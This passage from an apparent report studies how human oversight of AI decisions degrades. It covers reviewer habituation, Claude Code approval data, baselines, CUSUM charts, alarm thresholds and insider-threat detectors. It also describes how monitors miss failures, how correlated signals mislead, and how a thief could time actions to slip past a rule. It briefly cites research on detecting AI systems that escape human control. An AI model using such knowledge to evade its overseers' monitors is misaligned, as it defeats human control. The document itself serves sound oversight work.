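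Loss of skill happens more slowly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Bainbridge's point that operators lose their skills as automation takes over more of the work, which leaves them least prepared when they have to intervene. People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills at all. A reviewer who has not calculated a benefit by hand for three years could read every file carefully and still overlook a wrong rate. The argument is plausible, but some of the evidence they cite, such as a study of people writing essays with a language model, concerns doing a task with AI rather than checking its decisions. Their proposed remedies include rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them ways to keep using their professional skills.

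The table applies each cause to the reviewer who catches six of eight wrong decisions a day and makes four needless overrides. The figures are invented.

| What changes | Overrides per day | Wrong decisions let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 |
| Learning: she makes one needless override instead of four | 7 | 2 |
| Justified trust: the machine's errors halve and she reads three-quarters of the files | About 5 | About 2 |
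| Workload: she has 300 cases and reads 200 | 10 | 6 |
| Habituation: she reads half of the files | 5 | 5 |
| Loss of skill: she reads everything but catches half of the errors | 8 | 4 |

The reviewer who has lost her skills lets twice as many errors through, but she is still checking in good faith, so this is not an oversight failure. She needs training, whereas the habituated reviewer needs to start reading again. Justified trust and habituation both result in about five overrides a day.

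### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Yu and colleagues looked for this kind of drift in public GitHub records. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Half of them had done 17 reviews or fewer. Approval rates were far below 100% because reviewers could also request changes or only comment.

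The researchers compared the reviews in two ways. They split each person's record at its midpoint in time, and they divided all the reviews into deciles by how experienced the reviewer was at the time of the review.

| Measure | Early | Late | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves of each record |
| Approval rate | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last decile |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last decile |
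| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last decile |
| Median waiting time | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves of each record |

Reviewers left 22% fewer comments and wrote 28% fewer words per review. Fewer requests for changes accounted for 5.6 points of the 14.5-point rise in approvals across the deciles, and fewer comment-only reviews accounted for the rest. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

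To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient about all code, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved AI-written code less often than human-written code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for AI-written code. The gap was even wider in July, but the rate for human-written code that month is based on only 207 reviews.

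This is good evidence against general leniency. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because only 728 people appear in both sets of reviews and the researchers compared the two groups as a whole. Approval rates would also have diverged in this way if the AI-written code had improved, or if programmers had begun to give their easier tasks to agents and keep the harder ones. The AI-written changes did not get shorter, which is somewhat at odds with agents getting easier tasks, though a short change can be difficult.

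Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the drift. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that AI-written code deserves more trust. A growing backlog may have made them take longer and then approve, although longer waits and approval were only weakly related. Or they may have become habituated and started approving by reflex.

The researchers favour habituation, mainly because of how the number of comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable approval rate wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues reason that people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely. However, comments are an uncertain measure of inspection. Reviewers have less to say about good code than bad code, and an approval needs less explanation than a request for changes.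 If the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even among people who read every line.

They also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which seems to be evidence against better code as the cause. But they estimated both effects separately for each of 343 reviewers, who typically had 17 reviews each. Reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to tell apart with so few reviews.

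The study has no measure of code quality, which could answer the question. The four agents that account for nearly all of the reviews received updates during 2025, so their code may well have improved, in which case the higher approval rate could be a correct response. The researchers acknowledge this. The most useful missing figure is the share of approved changes that later proved defective, compared between the early and late parts of each reviewer's record.

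*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up with the same 400 reviewers, leaves that gap open but adds detail about the drift. The approval rate rose gradually, fitting a straight line better than a series of sudden steps. Each reviewer's comments moved away from her earlier ones in her own direction, so a personal baseline picked up changes that group averages missed. Overall, the reviewers' wording did not become less varied or less technical. Even with the best model, guesses about whether a set of five comments came from the later half of someone's record were right only 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so an office that waited for comments to get worse would probably notice the drift late.

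### How users of a coding agent change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar rise in approval among users of Claude Code, but interventions also rose. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

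Anthropic attributes this to users changing how they oversee the agent. A beginner who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a monitor that counted only individual approvals would show a decline in oversight, and one that counted only interruptions would show an improvement.

However, people also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic had its own model classify, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that beginners approve each action partly because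 that was the default setting. The figures for each level of experience cover only the users who reached it, and people who complete 750 sessions within a few months probably differ from those who give up after ten.

According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Such a change in the mix of tasks can alter approval and interruption rates even if overseers are as careful as before.

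Figures from Anthropic's staff come closer to measuring whether less intervention was justified. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that staff were right to trust a better agent more, but they may still have let more mistakes through on ordinary tasks, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks while the intervention average covers all sessions. Claude also rated the agent's success.

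Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that did count missed errors. The company paid 1,053 testers to use the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

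The decline fits habituation, but tiredness could also explain it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Habituation can explain only a small part of the failures, because most testers missed the command even early on. The testers also had little to lose and were working on code that was not their own. Anthropic published the result to promote an automated alternative to human approval.

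Anthropic reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that a high approval rate for routine requests can coexist with real scrutiny elsewhere. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for permission requests, but the user base and the work had changed by the time of the later figure, so the rise alone is weak evidence that users had become less careful.

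| Evidence | Follows the same people over time? | Measures errors that got through? |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews (Yu and colleagues) | Yes, for up to seven months | No |
| Claude Code users (Anthropic) | Not consistently, because many leave before 750 sessions | No |
| Testers and dangerous commands (Anthropic) | No | Yes, one command per person |

None of this evidence includes both a long record of the same people and a count of their errors. An office would need both to tell habituation from justified trust. The code-review study and the usage figures can both be right, because a programmer using an agent can run the code and interrupt if it fails, while a code reviewer who approves a change may have no later chance to stop it. The benefits reviewer is more like the code reviewer, since she can't run a claim to see whether it works.

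### Moving and fixed baselines

An office that expects drift may want to use a moving baseline, which is updated continually, for example by comparing each month with the one before. A fixed baseline keeps the same reference period, such as a reviewer's first full year after training.

Suppose a reviewer makes 4,000 decisions a month, and her override rate falls steadily from 4% to 2% over a year, or by about 0.17 percentage points a month. The standard error of a monthly rate, which measures how much it varies by chance, is about 0.3 points at the start (the square root of 0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000). The monthly fall is about half of that, so chance variation hides it. The table shows how the twelfth month compares with different baselines, allowing for chance variation in the baseline too.

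| Baseline | Override rate in the baseline | Fall to the current 2% | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous month | 2.17% | 0.17 points | 0.5 |
| Previous three months | 2.33% | 0.33 points | 1.2 |
| Previous 12 months | 3.08% | 1.08 points | 3.8 |
| Fixed: the year before the fall | 4.00% | 2.00 points | 6.2 |

If the office investigates any difference larger than three standard errors, the month-by-month comparison will probably never lead to an investigation, even though the reviewer has halved her overrides. Compared with the fixed baseline, her override rate should cross that limit in about the sixth month. A moving baseline can also detect slow drift, but only if it includes data from before most of the drift.

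The fixed baseline produces false alarms when the machine has really improved. Reviewer A, who catches 75% of wrong decisions and overrides 1% of right ones, has an override rate of 3.96% when the machine errs in 4% of cases. If a new version errs in 2%, her rate falls to 2.48%, although she is as good as before. That is more than four standard errors below her fixed baseline, so she will probably set off an alarm that month and every month afterwards. If each month were compared with the one before, she would stand out only in the month of the change.

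Skimming could lower her rate just as much, so a fixed baseline can show an office that the rate fell but not why. One clue is the timing, since a new version affects everyone at once and habituation usually builds up slowly. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its study of Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so the company concludes that better models were not the only cause. However, Anthropic notes that the product improves daily. Many small improvements to a machine can produce a trend as smooth as habituation does.

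### The cumulative-sum chart

A monthly comparison is also slow, because the office looks only at the end of the month. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart lets it update the evidence after every decision. Hospitals use these charts to follow surgeons' results. Steiner and Woodall (2016) warn in *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, that pooling results over time can delay the discovery of a change, and they recommend a CUSUM chart that allows for each patient's risk. According to course notes from Auburn University, the chart's main use is detecting gradual shifts.

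The office first chooses two override rates: the normal rate, c₀, and a changed rate that it wants to detect, c₁. After each decision it calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + W)

where W is a weight that depends on the decision. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the weights for medical complications, and the same formulas work for overrides:

- after an approval, W = ln((1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀))
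- after an override, W = ln(c₁ / c₀)

Each weight is the natural logarithm of the decision's probability under the changed rate divided by its probability under the normal rate. With a normal override rate c₀ of 4% and a changed rate c₁ of 2%, an approval adds 0.0206 and an override subtracts 0.693. The sum never falls below zero, so a long period of normal work cannot hide a later decline. The chart signals when the sum reaches a threshold that the office has set in advance.

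If a reviewer overrides every 25th decision, their score rises by 0.49 over 24 approvals, then returns to zero. The next table uses a threshold of 5 and shows the scores for a reviewer who overrides much less often.

| Decisions | Change | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 |
| 100 approvals | +2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 override | −0.69 | 1.37 |
| 50 approvals | +1.03 | 2.40 |
| 1 override | −0.69 | 1.71 |
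| 160 approvals | +3.30 | 5.01: signal |

The signal comes after 312 decisions, during the second day. Two overrides in 312 decisions are much more probable if the override rate is 2% than if it is 4%.

An office needs to know the average run length, which is the average number of decisions before a signal, to choose the threshold. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that this average should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. With a threshold of 5, a reviewer who stays at 4% would set off a signal by chance about once every 23,000 decisions, or once every six months or slightly less. If her rate suddenly dropped to 2%, the signal would take about 670 decisions on average, or a little over three days. Both calculations assume that her decisions are independent of one another. A higher threshold makes false signals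 rarer but delays the detection of real changes.

The chart can also adjust for case mix. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a version in which the weights depend on each patient's risk. The benefits office could replace that risk with p, each claim's normal chance of an override. If the office wants to detect a halving of the odds of an override, each approval adds ln(1 / (1 − p/2)). That is about 0.005 for a simple claim, where p is 1%, and 0.067 for a complex one, where p is 13%. The chart would reach the threshold of 5 after 998 simple approvals in a row, or 75 complex ones.

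A second sum can detect a rising override rate, which might mean the machine has developed a fault or the reviewer has become too suspicious.

The chart still depends on what the office expects. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* compared two charts for surgeons starting their careers. One surgeon's operating times stayed within the limits of a classical chart adjusted for case mix, but crossed the upper limit of the other, called a performance chart, four times in 134 operations. For new overseers, an office could adjust the expected override rate for experience so that normal learning does not cause a signal. But if most earlier recruits began to skim in their second year, the same adjustment would make skimming look like normal learning.

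### When to restart a baseline

A CUSUM chart with a normal rate of 4% has the same weakness as any fixed baseline. After the machine's error rate halves, the chart will repeatedly flag reviewers who are working well. The office should restart the baseline when the work or the meaning of the records changes, for instance after a new model version, a new claims rule, a move to another type of case or a change in software settings.

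From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so people who had not chosen another setting no longer approved each action themselves. An organisation that compared the number of human approvals in July and September might conclude that its staff had stopped overseeing the agent, when in fact the software no longer prompted them as often.

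A gradual decline in the reviewer's work is not a reason to restart the baseline, because restarting would make the lower standard the new normal. The same applies to a similar decline across the whole office, unless the office knows why it happened. A higher workload may justify a new comparison between reviewers, but the office should keep the old figures to see how many more errors reviewers miss because of the extra cases.

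After a new version arrives, it is risky to calculate the new baseline from a few weeks of new records, because reviewers may read less as soon as they hear that the machine has improved, and the baseline would include their skimming. A safer method is to audit a random sample of the new version's decisions to estimate its error rate. If that rate is about 2%, the office needs roughly 3,000 audited cases to estimate it to within half a percentage point. At 2 minutes and 24 seconds each, these would take 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time, and careful auditors would probably need longer.

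The office can then put the new error rate into the override-rate formula. For reviewer A, this gives a new normal rate of about 2.5%. If her actual rate settles at 1.5%, the machine's improvement does not fully explain the fall.

This matters more when updates are frequent. An office that resets its baseline to reviewers' latest records after every monthly release is in effect comparing each month with the one before, so it will again miss a slow decline. If it instead keeps its expectations of each reviewer fixed and updates only the machine's error rate, a reviewer's decline can still accumulate on the chart from one release to the next.

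## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms and missed failures

A limit of three standard errors and a cumulative-sum threshold of 5 both turn a continuous measure into an alarm or no alarm. Where the office sets such a limit determines how many innocent overseers it questions and how many oversight failures it misses.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the behaviour monitor gives each overseer one anomaly score a day. On days when overseers work properly, the scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On days with an oversight failure, they follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of 3.6. The curves overlap because proper work sometimes looks unusual and failures sometimes look ordinary. The office chooses a threshold, and every score above it raises an alarm.

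| Threshold | Normal days that raise an alarm | Failure days that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 35% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes more than 90% of the false alarms but increases the share of failure days missed from 5% to 27%. These figures assume a gap of 3.6 standard deviations between normal and failure days, which is generous. If the gap were 2, a threshold that flags 1% of normal days would catch only 37% of failure days.

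Plotting the right-hand column against the middle one for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Axelsson (2000) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a useless detector lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. For example, a monitor that raised alarms on a random half of all days would catch half of the failures and flag half of the normal days. Changing the threshold moves the office to a different point on its curve. Catching more failures at the same false alarm rate requires a higher curve, which only better records or a better baseline can provide.

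Changing the threshold does little for a detector that cannot reliably tell suspicious activity from normal activity. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise suspicious emails from the US energy company Enron, then tested it on 2,000 invented emails about running facilities, 300 of them suspicious. At the threshold that had worked best for Enron, it flagged none of the new emails. At a very low threshold it flagged all of them, and at a threshold chosen for the new emails it still flagged 94%. Retraining on the new kind of email solved most of the problem, although these emails were generated from templates, which probably made them easy to learn. An office that buys a monitor with a threshold set elsewhere could have similar trouble.

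### A rule for choosing it

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how common failures are. The likelihood ratio of a score is its probability on a failure day divided by its probability on a normal day. In the example above, a score of 2.33 has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6.

Let p be the prior chance of an oversight failure, meaning the chance before anyone looks at the score. The odds of a failure are then p/(1 − p), and the score multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. An alarm is worth raising if the expected cost of staying silent (the chance of a failure times the cost of missing it) is greater than the expected cost of the alarm (the chance that the overseer is working properly times the cost of a false alarm). Rearranging gives the rule:

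raise an alarm if likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed failure)

The loss from a false alarm includes the investigator's time and the strain on an innocent overseer. The loss from a missed failure is the harm that an alarm would have prevented, minus the burden of investigating it. The next table applies the rule to inattention and to compromised accounts (accounts that someone else is using). The prior probabilities and losses are invented.

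| Failure | Prior chance on a given day | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | Failures caught | Normal days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 1 in 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 95% | 2.5% |
| Compromised account | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 3.91 | 38% | 0.005% |
| Compromised account | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 3.08 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Compromised account | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 | 6.7 | 2.33 | 90% | 1% |

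Few offices could confidently estimate how bad a missed day or a false alarm is, but they can use the rule to work out what their existing threshold implies about the two. An office that flags 1% of normal days in order to find compromised accounts is treating one missed day as if it were as bad as 1,500 false alarms. It may believe that if a thief could redirect large payments, but it should know that its threshold implies it.

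The rule also allows different thresholds for different people. In Kausar and colleagues' system, each user has a trust score that starts at 0.7, rises by 0.05 after a false alarm and falls by 0.18 after a true alarm. More trust means a higher threshold, which is roughly what the rule gives for someone with a lower prior chance of failure. A patient wrongdoer could set off a few harmless alarms to gain trust, but the effect is small in this system because trust stops at 0.95 and the threshold could only rise from 4.24 to 4.54. Administrators have a threshold 1.2 points above that of ordinary staff, which makes sense to the extent that unusual activity is a normal part of their job. But a compromised administrator can also do more damage, which is a reason for a lower threshold under the rule.

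### Rare failures and common ones

If an organisation has 500 overseers who each work 250 days a year, its monitor makes 125,000 daily checks a year. At the threshold of 2.33, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of normal days.

| Per year | Compromised account (1 day in 10,000) | Inattention (1 day in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Days with the failure | 12.5 | 12,500 |
| True alarms | 11 | 11,250 |
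| False alarms | 1,250 | 1,125 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 91% |
| Failure days without an alarm | 1 | 1,250 |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. For inattention, an alarm is very probably right. For compromised accounts, an investigator would have to check about 112 alarms to find each true one, because false alarms on 1% of a very large number of normal days far outnumber correct alarms on 90% of a dozen compromised days.

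People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they interpret an alarm, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

He then applies the same arithmetic to a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so about one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one record in 100,000. If the detection rate fell to 70%, 58% of alarms would still be true. With 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% would be. Axelsson concludes that such a system is limited mainly by its ability to suppress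 false alarms, and much less by its ability to recognise intrusions.

A monitor with a high share of true alarms can still be hard to use. The inattention column means about 50 alarms every working day, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. The compromised-account column means five a day, or two and a half hours, which an organisation could manage if it was willing to accept 56 hours of work for each true alarm. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring when the failure is common. About 1.1% of days without an alarm involve inattention, while roughly one in 100,000 involves a compromised account.

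Nobody has measured either prior chance for overseers, but inattention may be common. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, reported that operators review outputs less critically once AI agents prove useful. If inattention affected one day in 100 rather than one in ten, 48% of the alarms would be true. If it affected half of all days, the same calculation would give 99%, but the office would have calculated its baseline largely from inattentive work, so the monitor would no longer catch 90% of it.

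Axelsson objects that his own calculation assumes an intrusion affects a single event, when someone using a stolen identity may leave traces over a longer period. Suppose the 12.5 compromised days come as two or three episodes that each last a working week, and the office waits for two flagged days in the same week before raising an alarm. About one normal week in 1,000 then raises an alarm, which adds up to about 25 false alarms a year, and the monitor catches practically every episode. One alarm in 11 is true instead of one in 112. These figures assume that an innocent overseer's odd days are unrelated, but they often aren't. For example, someone who travels with a replacement laptop looks odd all week.

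### What a late alarm costs

Missed failures by the monitor lead to missed interventions by the overseer. If the benefits reviewer's hit rate falls from 75% to 25%, she catches two of the day's eight wrong decisions instead of six, so four more errors get through each day. In general,

extra errors = decisions per day × machine's error rate × fall in hit rate × days until the office acts

A delay of ten working days gives 200 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 10 = 40 errors. If nobody notices for a year, the total is 1,000.

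A monitor that catches 90% of failure days may still never flag some failing overseers. If each day's result were independent, the monitor would flag a failing overseer after 1.1 days on average, and nearly all of them within two days. But a reviewer whose skimming keeps her score just below the threshold on Monday will probably skim the same way on Tuesday, so a 10% miss rate can also mean that the monitor never flags one in ten failing overseers. That is much worse for claimants than a short delay, and the miss rate alone doesn't show which is happening.

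The cumulative-sum chart makes it easier to calculate how many more errors get through when the threshold is raised to reduce false alarms. The same fall in hit rate would roughly halve Reviewer A's override rate. With a threshold of 5, the chart would detect this after about 670 decisions on average, by which time about 13 extra errors would have got through. Raising the threshold to 6 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, but it adds about 160 decisions to the delay and lets three more errors through. An office that can correct a payment later would probably accept that trade-off, but a hospital might not.

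Kausar and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated organisation of 42 people, eight of them malicious. Raising the threshold of a conventional alarm system from 3 to 7 increased the share of flagged people who were malicious from 35% to 46%. But it also reduced the share of malicious people caught from 91% to 75% and lengthened the average delay from 13 to 39 simulation steps, which have no fixed length in real time.

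### What false alarms do to the people who read them

An investigator who reads the monitor's alarms is also checking an automated system's decisions, and she can become careless for the same reasons as the reviewer. If she dismissed every alarm about compromised accounts, she would be right 99% of the time.

When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested how many false alarms computer-security staff would tolerate, so he relied on research into power stations, mills and ships. It suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. He also mentions old security lore that a burglar should tamper with an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

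For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming. One respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200. The researchers, who also interviewed 21 people at seven centres, describe checking alarms as tedious work that can lead to burnout and eventually to desensitisation, in which people stop responding to alarms properly.

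The title's 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. The interviews also suggest that most of these alarms were what another participant called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the condition it is looking for but the condition has a legitimate explanation. One centre's customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained the words "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. In a benefits office, an alarm set off by a reviewer quickly approving a batch of related claims would also be a benign trigger.

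The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A higher threshold reduces alarms that arise by chance, but the furniture shop's sales would match the rule perfectly at any threshold. Avoiding alarms like these requires more context, such as a list of the customer's products or, in the benefits office, a record of which claims belong together. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, similarly argue that researchers should study false positives as thoroughly as true ones.

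Alahmadi and colleagues use the 2013 theft of card data from Target, a US retailer, to show how an alarm can fail after it goes off. A new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. The researchers suspect that mistrust of alarms contributed, but had no direct evidence of what the Minneapolis team was thinking. Fear of blame can make the problem worse. Participants at centres that work for outside customers described analysts who passed on too many alarms, partly for fear of missing something.

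Not everyone agrees that false alarms are a serious burden. A 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that people in security operations centres did not consider false alarms a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to examine this contradiction. Their finding about benign triggers could explain some of it, since people who don't count these as false alarms will report far fewer. However, their study had few participants, who were recruited through the researchers' contacts.

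In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true problem in 83% of cases, but they could hardly ever give a correct justification. This shows that people who work among many alarms can still sort them fairly well, but not whether they would do so after a long run of false ones. An overseer who is wrongly suspected would also want a better reason than most of these employees could give.

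### Results on simulated insiders

There are no public records of overseers who stopped checking, so the closest thing to a test is research on insiders, people who misuse access their employer gave them. Most of this research uses the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which Elbasheer and Akinfaderin also used for their transformer. One version, r4.2, covers 1,000 employees of a fictional company over 18 months, 70 of whom acted maliciously. Kausar and colleagues tested several detectors on a subset of 252 users, in which about 1.3% of the daily records were malicious.

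| Detector | False alarms per day | Malicious users caught | Flagged users who were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules and thresholds | 79.72 | 100% | 33% |
| Isolation forest (an anomaly detector) | 15.08 | 90% | 46% |
| Combined evidence | 6.32 | 81% | 58% |
| Email evidence only | 0.70 | 60% | 43% |
| Text-based anomaly detector | 0.42 | 3% | 3% |

The fall from 79.72 false alarms a day to 6.32 is large, but it started from a very poor baseline, since the conventional system flagged more than half of all innocent daily records. The percentages in the table are consistent with a sample that contains all 70 malicious employees. If so, the conventional system caught all 70 by flagging about 215 of the 252 users, while the combined system missed about 13.

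Counting by user also makes the combined system look better than it is, because a user counts as caught after one confirmed alarm. The paper's other figures imply that only about one flagged day in 18 was malicious. Malicious days were more than 100 times as common in this sample as compromised days are in the 500-overseer example, so a real organisation should expect a smaller share of its alarms to be true.

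The lowest figure, 0.42 false alarms a day, means little without the detection rate, because that detector caught almost nobody. The email-only detector also produced few false alarms, 0.70 a day, but caught 60% of the malicious users. The text-based detector turned each day's figures into a short description and compared the descriptions using a general-purpose language tool, which was evidently a poor way to find anomalies. The researchers also trained it on only 20,000 records, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others.

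*INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) shows why a false-alarm rate also needs a base rate. It reports a detector that found 96.8% of malicious activities in the r4.2 dataset and wrongly flagged 4.76% of normal ones, with 96.3% of its alarms being correct. But the dataset contains 4,478 normal activities for every malicious one. In those proportions, these rates would produce about 220 false alarms for every true one, so only around 0.5% of alarms would be correct. For 96.3% to be correct, the test data would have to contain slightly more malicious activities than normal ones, which is not true of any employer's workforce.

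The CERT dataset is entirely synthetic, although both papers describe it as real. Kausar and colleagues call it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset", and Song and Zheng refer to "real-world datasets", although they also explain that experts added the malicious activities by hand. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) criticises CERT for its narrow range of behaviour, for lacking logs from the services that handle employees' logins, and for having no safeguard against contradictory records. He also cites results showing that existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulated dataset. F1 combines the share of threats caught with the share of alarms that are true. Flynt was introducing a competing dataset, which is also synthetic and has only three people who pose a threat, but the lower score on ChimeraLog suggests that CERT is too easy.

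For monitoring overseers, the kind of misconduct in the data is a bigger limitation. The malicious employees in CERT upload files to WikiLeaks, copy data to memory sticks before joining a competitor, or install software that records a supervisor's typing. All of these leave extra traces in the logs, unlike approving cases without reading them. The results therefore don't show how often the detectors would notice an overseer who approves cases unread.

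### Rules for known patterns

The office can look for a specific pattern it has decided in advance to treat as suspicious, instead of scoring how unusual a day was. Computer-security specialists call such rules signatures. According to Axelsson, signatures find known attacks quickly but have difficulty with unknown ones. Anomaly detection can find new attacks, but an attacker may train the system to treat his activity as normal.

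For rare failures, a good rule has a great advantage over a general score because its likelihood ratio can be much higher. Suppose the office writes a rule for a particular fraud in which someone logs in from a new device, changes a claimant's bank details and approves a payment to the new account within the hour. The rule might match only half of the days on which an account is compromised, but if it matches just one normal day in 50,000, its likelihood ratio is 25,000.

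| Per year, for 500 overseers | General anomaly alarm | Rule for one known fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised days caught | 11 of 12.5 | 6 of 12.5 |
| False alarms | 1,250 | 2 or 3 |

These figures are invented, and a real rule might do worse. Thieves who know the rule can wait two hours before approving the payment. The office could widen the rule to cover a whole day, but it would then flag more honest work too. Axelsson likewise notes that a more general signature catches more variants of an attack but causes more false alarms. Writing a rule therefore also involves choosing a threshold.

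In Axelsson's comparison of published results, signature systems did better than anomaly detectors. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his installation could tolerate, while the best signature system came close to the requirement. However, he had only one study of anomaly detectors, and its methods are now more than 30 years old. The signature systems were tested on simulated traffic, in an evaluation sponsored by the US military research agency DARPA, and their detection rates fell sharply for previously unseen attacks.

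By 1988, researchers were recommending that organisations use both specific rules and a general score, and this combination works well for monitoring overseers. Bribes, threats and stolen accounts are so rare that a general score would produce far more false alarms than real detections, so the office needs specific rules for the forms it can foresee. A general score is more useful for inattention, which is common and takes many forms. The office can also use the score to find patterns it had not foreseen and then write rules for them.

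### Combining signals

Two weak signals can together provide strong evidence. The general alarm catches 90% of compromised days and flags 1% of normal ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90. If the office adds a second signal that is equally accurate and independent of the first, the ratios multiply to 8,100. Independent here means that among normal days, one signal doesn't make the other more likely, and that the same holds among failure days. The signals will still often appear together across all days, because a failure sets off both.

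| Alarm requires | Compromised days caught | True alarms per year | False alarms per year | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 11 | 1,250 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 81% | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Three independent signals | 73% | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Two signals that share half of their false alarms | 81% | 10 | 625 | 1.6% |

An office could easily end up in the situation in the last row. A reviewer's new laptop sets off both the unfamiliar-device signal and the typing-rhythm signal, because its keyboard is different, so the two are not independent evidence. If half of the normal days that set off one signal also set off the other, the combined likelihood ratio is 162. An office that multiplied the ratios as if the signals were independent would believe that 45% of its alarms were true when the real share was 1.6%. Short decision times and few opened documents have the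 same weakness, because one batch of related claims can cause both. The unfamiliar-device signal would be better paired with a run of approvals that all pay into one bank account, which a new laptop does not explain.

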